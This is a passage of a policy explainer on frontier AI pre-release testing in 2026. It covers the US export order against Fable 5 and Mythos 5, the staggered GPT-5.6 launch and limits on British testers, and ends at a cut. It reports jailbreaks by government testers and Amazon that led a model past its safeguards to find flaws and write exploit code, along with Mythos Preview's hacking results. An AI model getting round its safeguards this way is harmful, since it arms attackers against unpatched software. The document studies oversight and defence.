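# Standing pre-release testing versus case-by-case government intervention in frontier AI

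## Background: how frontier models are tested before release, and by whom

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies that build these models test them before release, and government scientists in the United States and Britain also test some of them under voluntary arrangements. Governments that want a larger role can set up a standing review, a permanent testing process whose scope, tests, deadlines and possible outcomes developers know before they submit a model. They can also intervene case by case, making a request or issuing an order about one model without a published standard or procedure.

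In June 2026 the US government made two case-by-case interventions within two weeks, one involving Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both companies asked for a durable process instead. Whether such a process would work better depends partly on law and politics and partly on what people can learn from testing a frontier model.

### Between training and general release

A large language model first learns from a huge body of text. Its developer then trains it further, in a stage called post-training, to turn it into an assistant with certain habits and limits. Along the way, the developer saves copies, or snapshots, and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Most of the results in the model's system card come from the final snapshot with safeguards on, but some of the tests for catastrophic risk used the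 helpful-only version.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. Developers give the model tasks that a computer can score, run trials comparing people who use the model with people who don't, and ask outside experts to draw out its most dangerous capabilities. The helpful-only version matters here because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task.

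A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model stop harmful use. Those protections include the refusals that the model learned in training and also classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers for forbidden content. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. To do this well they need a lot of access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave American and British government testers:

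- prototypes of its classifiers before they went live
- versions of the model with every level of protection from none to full
- documents on the design of the safeguards and their known weaknesses, including the specific requests they should block
- the classifiers' scores, in real time

Anthropic says that a jailbreak built by government testers led it to redesign its safeguards instead of patching a single vulnerability. The company chose which findings to publish, but this is still a concrete example of government testers getting a product changed without any legal power over it.

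After the tests, the developer decides what the results mean. At Anthropic, specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment on catastrophic risk. The Mythos Preview card acknowledges that this takes considerable judgment. The model had reached the ceiling on many of the tests with objective scores, so the company relied on trends over time and on reports from staff who had used the model, evidence it called noisy and subjective. Late in the process, it also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. A government reviewer using the same tests would face the same difficulty.

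Release often comes in stages. A developer may give trusted partners access before the general public, or it may sell one model in two forms, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly. The developer's own staff get access even earlier. Anthropic began using an early version of an older model, Mythos Preview, internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review, and announced the model six weeks later. A company may therefore have been using a model for weeks when a test "before release" begins.

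The system card is the public record of this testing. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre, describes system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy their systems. They are long and often informative, but companies write them about their own products.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview made pre-release testing more consequential because it was very good at hacking. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing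 tools had run five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering, and it could often write the code to exploit them.

The same skill helps defenders fix flaws and attackers exploit them. Anthropic decided against general release. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. No rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. According to the system card, neither did its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework under which it manages catastrophic risk.

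*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, provides independent evidence for the hacking claims. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks; no model had completed any before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

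Those figures were soon out of date. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer snapshot had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second one that the April version had failed to solve. The institute had also noticed in April that performance was still rising when its computing budget ran out. Such a score applies to one snapshot and one computing budget, which complicates writing a fixed threshold into a rule.

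A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't easily check that number, but Anthropic's parallel scan of open-source software is easier to judge because reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating, so the model overrated the severity of real flaws more often than it reported false ones. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had a patch by 22 May, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

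That backlog is the best reason for a company or government to care about when a model is released. Until a known flaw is patched, a public model with these skills helps attackers find and exploit it, and each week that only defenders have the model shortens the backlog. Anthropic wrote in the same update that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for such a model, and that many companies would soon have a model like it. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

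### The government bodies

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, the Commerce Department promised that standards imposed in the name of national security would no longer limit innovators. The unit became CAISSI after a directive of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The News International, *Trump's super intelligence rebrand*, 2026). Most documents cited in this debate predate that change and use CAISI.

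The centre's duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers, conducting unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. CAISI is thus an evaluator with a promotional role, not a regulator. Its independence from the White House is also in some doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

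Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of models with strong cyber capabilities. It gives roles to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's agency for electronic intelligence and the security of government networks, and to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity policy. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, lists the NSA first among the agencies that were to develop the review's classified tests.

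The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, runs the licensing system for transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners. An export-control directive requires a licence before foreign nationals may receive a named technology. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the model's system card, records that such a directive preceded the suspension of Fable 5 on 12 June.

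Britain's AI Security Institute has a long run of comparable test results that no American institution matches. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that the institute has run the same cyber tests on models since 2023 and so could compare Mythos Preview directly with its predecessors. The institute's access to American models depends on the companies and, lately, on the US government. The Trump administration asked developers to stop sharing unreleased models with the institute, then reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

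### Voluntary testing since 2024

The first American agreements date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute would do research with the companies and suggest safety improvements. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted at the time in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

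On 5 May 2026, four weeks after the Glasswing announcement, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also says the government renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or absent safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements support testing in classified settings.

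Neither announcement mentions a power to block, meaning legal authority to stop, suspend or reverse a release. The stated aims in 2026 were to share information, inform the government about what models can do, and encourage "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the company and the rest of the government, but the company may still release the model. The public may not learn what happened either, because the 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

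Later federal steps were also voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished its testing framework under the executive order in August but had not published it in September. At the end of September, six firms signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

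### Five questions that separate the two approaches

Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026), published the day after the May agreements, defended early testing but warned that it becomes risky without statutory limits, clear standards, timelines, appeal rights and protection from political interference. One can check any arrangement for most of these safeguards, whatever it is called.

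- What triggers a review? In a standing review a published criterion does, and a developer can tell months ahead whether its next model will meet it. In a case-by-case intervention the trigger is an official's worry about a particular model.
- By what standard do the reviewers judge? They might compare the model with a fixed level of capability, with models already on the market, or with the strength of its safeguards, and the same test results could pass on one of these and fail on another.
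- How long does it take? Executive Order 14409 asks for up to 30 days. Carvao quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who wants "a few days or a few weeks". A one-off request need not come with an end date.
- What record is kept? A system card records the company's reasoning. A government that intervenes may leave no public account of its own, and then the next developer has no precedent to go by.
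- Who can appeal, and to whom? CAISI's agreements leave a developer nothing to appeal, because CAISI issues no decisions. An order to hold back a model is a decision, and an informal request can have the same effect while leaving a court little to review. People outside the company may also want to contest a clearance that they think reckless, and a process that hears only developers would give them no way to do it.

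## The interventions of 2026: Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and access for British testers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and federal agencies had until August to design the voluntary review it called for. Anthropic and OpenAI both had major releases planned for June, so officials dealt with those models without a process to follow. In September the White House intervened again, this time over who could test new models first. Much of the evidence about these cases comes from the companies or from officials who spoke anonymously, and the accounts contradict each other on some points.

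### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The later 5.1 versions were split the same way. According to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for the executive order.

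Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute among the groups that spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company says that the government approved the deployment. This claim rests on one anonymous source with an interest in the matter, and Anthropic's statement doesn't mention any approval. If the source is right, the government changed its mind within three days.

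A report from Amazon changed the situation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting the model past its safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. It adds that weaker models already on the market could do the same. Fox Business described a much more serious problem, a workaround found by Amazon and five other companies that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The two accounts can't both be right. If Anthropic's is correct, the government recalled a product over a minor flaw, whereas Fox Business's account would mean that Anthropic had accidentally given the public access to its most dangerous model.

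It's also unclear how the report reached the White House. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns there before the government acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, would neither confirm nor deny this at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

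#### The order of 12 June

The government and Anthropic give very different accounts of that Friday. A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the government's request to fix the problem seriously enough, and that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The official called this "recklessness" and said it had damaged the government's trust in the company. People at the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House felt that Anthropic could have avoided export controls by engaging more deeply.

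A source close to Anthropic denied most of this to the same outlet. The source said there was no retreat and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and the company never refused to fix anything. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

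In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to, and Fable 5 was still online when the order came. The accounts differ on whether Anthropic had enough information to act on. By the administration's own account, officials were reacting to the company's attitude as well as to the model. Before release, a developer can test whether its model crosses a capability threshold, but not whether officials will find its executives responsive enough.

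At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for certain exports, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. From that moment, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, whether inside or outside the United States.

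Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to a Reuters reporter who saw a copy of the letter. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, and others questioned whether it covers a model that customers can only use online.

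The order restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone worldwide because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. With some weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built an identity check and kept serving Americans, so the lack of notice probably affected how many people lost access more than the order's wording did. Those who lost access included the cyber defenders for whom Anthropic had released Mythos 5.

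#### Eighteen days of negotiation

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day. Amodei dropped out of the meetings on re-releasing Fable, and his co-founder Tom Brown took his place. Officials were happier with the talks after that, according to an Axios report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*.

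Congress knew little more than the public did. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had measured other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria the department would use to lift the requirement, and who would decide. In a standing review, a developer would know most of those answers before it submitted a model.

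The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place and noted that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios could not establish exactly how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

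The version with fewer safeguards was back in use, while Fable 5, the heavily protected version, stayed offline for the time being. This makes much more sense if the government was mainly deciding which people to trust than if it was judging the strength of the safeguards, even though a gap in the safeguards had started the affair.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter to Brown (quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said in a post on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

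#### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic made a narrow technical change by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't think any developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and a classifier aimed at one known technique doesn't guarantee protection against new ones.

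Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and will assign technical staff to work beside the evaluators.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, and share the new safeguards that it builds in response. Officials will also see its threat intelligence reports before publication.
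- It will set up teams for joint research on the government's priorities and supply a significant amount of computing power.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

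Most of this extends work that Anthropic was already doing with government testers. The government promised nothing in return, such as finishing a review by a certain date or explaining a future order. Anthropic did in effect ask for such commitments when it wrote that strong regulation should codify the rules and apply them equally to all frontier developers. It objected to how the government had used its power, but it had already said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

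The Commerce Department gave its fullest public explanation at the July hearing, in answer to hostile questions. Kessler said no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in reviewing licence applications, but the bureau can issue an "is informed" letter without their sign-off. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department.

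That answer seems at odds with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If both statements are accurate, the department's experts thought highly of safeguards that its leadership had treated as a national security emergency. However, CAISI may have formed this view only after the order, and the public knows of it only from Anthropic.

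Anthropic returned to the market by negotiating with the Commerce Department, which had shut it out. The lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It asked a federal court on 23 June to set the order aside, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later. The text of the order became public only because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

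### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's early cooperation with the government evidently did not make the restrictions on GPT-5.6 predictable. The company had kept the government informed about the model for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. OpenAI expected that it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

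On Wednesday 24 June Altman spoke with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The next day news broke that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. With Fable 5, the government had acted three days after its launch.

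A source told Axios that the government intervened this time because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that intervening was now its practice for models of that calibre. A source in Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, said that OpenAI and the administration both regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos.

This is closer to a standard than anything in the Fable case because a developer can at least compare its model with Mythos, but the result depends on the test. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the largest version of the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one benchmark for exploiting software flaws, using about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI concluded that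 the model fell short of the "Critical" level in the company's own risk framework. The government had published no equivalent level.

#### A request with an order in the background

The government issued no order. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) note in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But the request came 13 days after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's best models off the market, and Fable 5 was still offline. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. He said this after the GPT-5.6 episode had ended, so it doesn't prove that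 anyone threatened OpenAI in June, but it makes it hard to believe that OpenAI could have comfortably declined the request.

The preview began on Friday 26 June, the same day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that the launch was limited to the United States.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved OpenAI's trusted partners or was only told who they were. In its public post, OpenAI wrote of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds like notification. Altman had told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the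 government gave feedback, but also that the initial users had government approval, so "approval" seems the better word. There were no published criteria for getting on the list, and a company left off it had nowhere to appeal.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. Altman wrote in his memo that the process was "not our preferred long term model". In its public post, the company said that such a process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and it wanted a "repeatable process" for later models. The German broadcaster DW reported that Altman also posted that the process wasn't quite "optimal".

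#### "No such permission"

CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a source confirmed on Tuesday 7 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release all three versions of GPT-5.6 to the public on Thursday 9 July. The limited preview lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

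That is a modest delay. Mowshowitz, who considered the policy terrible, thought the first few weeks of such a process do little harm, because other preparations take that time anyway. He also agreed that a staggered release slows only the public's access, not the company's work on its next model. OpenAI was probably hurt more by being unable to tell customers or investors when the restrictions would end.

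A White House official then disputed that there had been any green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios. Companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, the official said, and the executive order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

This may well be right as a description of the law, since nobody has pointed to an order that bound OpenAI. It fits less well with what other officials had said. A week earlier, Lutnick had announced that the government had worked to "approve" Fable 5, and before the preview he had reportedly wanted to know that every relevant agency had approved GPT-5.6. If the government never gave permission, there is no decision for it to explain, for a court to review or for the next developer to use as a precedent.

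### Access for British testers

The June restrictions worried America's allies. DW reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". In September the same worry spread to Britain's AI Security Institute.

The first sign came in early September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 after leaving the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of public release only a week before. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that some people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. The European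 Union's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks, but it had no access to 5.1 either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes both reports. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

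The official's reasoning is easy to follow. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the first government to run it can learn about weaknesses in its own networks before anyone else does. But making the British institute wait means fewer skilled testers examine a model before release, unless the company also delays the release.

The same official called the arrangement "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but that is hard to reconcile with the earlier British tests. British testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch and on GPT-6 Astra only weeks before Politico's report. American agencies may have gone first both times, in which case the policy existed but hadn't delayed the British tests much. Without a published text, the institute couldn't tell whether it faced a settled rule or a new demand.

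It's also uncertain how far the request explains Anthropic's conduct. Politico reported that the company appeared to have agreed to it, but Anthropic declined to comment. When it announced Mythos 5.1, the company had said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that it was coordinating with the government to widen access in the US and abroad.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give British testers early access. Neither the administration nor the two companies had immediately commented, according to a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times. One newspaper's report is thin evidence for a change of government policy. If the report is correct, the request was reversed within 17 days of becoming public, and officials announced neither the request nor its reversal. Britain had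 no formal channel for contesting the request, and the institute had only ever had access because the companies chose to give it.

### Later in the year

Customer vetting continued after GPT-5.6. Later in the summer, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government's approval for the organisations in their early-access programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak, under a federal programme called Gold Eagle. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises the report, which relied on two unnamed people. The White House said that participation was voluntary. If CNBC's sources are right, an improvised request in June became routine within a few months. It was still not a standing review, because officials carried it out in private and developers and customers had to guess at the criteria.

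The formal framework under the executive order, still unpublished in September, has a similar weakness. It was to apply only to closed models, which their developers tightly control, and not to openly released ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Semafor reported that prominent organisations on both the left and the right had written to ask for the framework's publication. Without the text, outsiders couldn't judge whether a model like Fable 5 would fare any better under the framework than Fable 5 had without it.

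Two later government actions were of a different kind. In late September Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from advancing its frontier models (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). That request went to a judge, who hears both sides and has to give reasons. In October the president's new AI task force told developers across the industry to report security incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No further federal request about the release of a single named model appears to have become public by early December.

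| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | British testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instrument | Export-control order to one company | Informal White House request | Informal White House request |
| Trigger | Amazon's report of a jailbreak, after release | "Mythos-like" capability, before release | Any new frontier model, according to one official |
| Standard | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence; no published test | Comparison with Mythos; no published test | None; the request set only the order of testing |
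| Time | Immediate effect, no end date; lifted after 18 days | No fixed end date; 13-day preview | Until US tests were complete; reportedly dropped 17 days after it became public |
| Record | Private letter that the press published; testimony in July | Company statements; White House denial that it gave permission | Anonymous officials only |
| Appeal | Negotiation with the issuing department; a customer's lawsuit | None | None |
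| Outcome | Both models back, with a new classifier and four commitments | Full public release set for 9 July | British access allowed again, according to one newspaper |

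## What a transparent testing regime would require, step by step

The federal framework that grew out of Executive Order 14409 is complete, but few people can read it. The White House planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). De Mooy's Tech Policy Press essay *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) proposed a way to judge the framework anyway.

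De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. What matters to her is whether the review works as a "governance process" or as a "reservation of discretion". In a governance process, everyone can see the thresholds, the time limits and the possible outcomes, and somebody has to answer for the decision. Under a reservation of discretion, the result depends on relationships and too often on politics. She thinks a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions:

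- Which models does the review cover?
- How long can it last, and what happens if the time runs out?
- Who gets early access, who chooses them, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves most of this open. The NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and developers can give the government access to them for up to 30 days. The order contains no rule on extensions, no list of outcomes, no duty to give reasons and no appeal process. Its final clause, which is standard in executive orders, denies anyone a right to enforce the order against the government, so a developer could not enforce the 30-day limit if officials took 40 days. The unpublished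 framework may fill some of these gaps.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined a fuller process, which included testing models for dangerous capabilities, bringing in outside experts, letting the assessed risk determine how a developer may release a model, and repeating the assessment when new information turns up. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a testing regime, concludes that most of what would make the regime work doesn't exist yet, including the definitions of its thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing.

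### Scope and notice

Before it finishes training a model, a developer should be able to predict whether the model will need a review. Outsiders can't predict this under the federal framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as an unknown.

Most proposals begin with computing power, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover models that take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, but only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Trahan and her Republican co-sponsor, sets the computing threshold ten times higher. It also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay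 under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

De Mooy would use computing power only to screen for models that developers must submit for testing, not to judge whether those models are dangerous. Better algorithms let smaller training runs produce more capable models. She would pair the screen with capability tests and update both over time. Writing a good capability threshold is a separate, harder problem, and it may not be possible.

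The scope rule also has to cover which updates to existing models need testing, because developers make updates constantly and nobody could review every change. Anthropic's proposed rule for system cards would adapt well to this. It would require a developer to publish a new card if a model was materially more capable than anything the developer had deployed before, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

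Next, the developer would notify the government before release so that reviewers can reserve staff and computers. Under the executive order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development will count as covered. A full rule would specify how long before release the developer must give notice, how quickly officials must answer, and whether the developer can rely on the answer if the model doesn't change much.

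The rule must also specify which release the testing period comes before. The order's 30 days precede the planned release to "other trusted partners", not the public launch. If those partners then have exclusive access for a month, the public waits two months even though the government has kept to its 30 days.

### What the developer submits, and how testers protect it

This step is the least speculative, because companies already do much of it voluntarily. A complete submission would contain:

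- the developer's own test results, with nothing blacked out
- a fixed snapshot of the model, as the public would get it
- the same snapshot with its safeguards removed
- documents on how the safeguards work and where they are weak
- the names of staff who can answer questions during the review

The snapshot has to stay fixed so that the results apply to the version people eventually use. The checklist should be public, and reviewers should have only a few days to report anything missing. Otherwise, reviewers could delay any model by asking for one more document, and a developer could submit an incomplete file and blame the reviewers for the delay.

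Evaluators should keep their access after the first delivery. Anthropic wants them to get reasonable answers to their questions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private auditor. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), these auditors would have access to unredacted materials and records at any time.

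A model without safeguards is dangerous to hand over, and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are valuable to thieves. The executive order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but leaves the details to the framework. Anthropic would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture or size, and would require security proportionate to the harm a leak could do. In practice, testers might use the model on the developer's servers where possible, and the agency might log every session and delete whatever it received when the review ends.

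The order also mentions limits on "use", which have received too little attention. As an intelligence agency, the NSA has an interest in a model that finds unknown flaws in other people's software. Before submitting a model, a developer should know whether the agency may use it for anything besides testing, and what officials will do with the flaws they find.

### The tests and the clock

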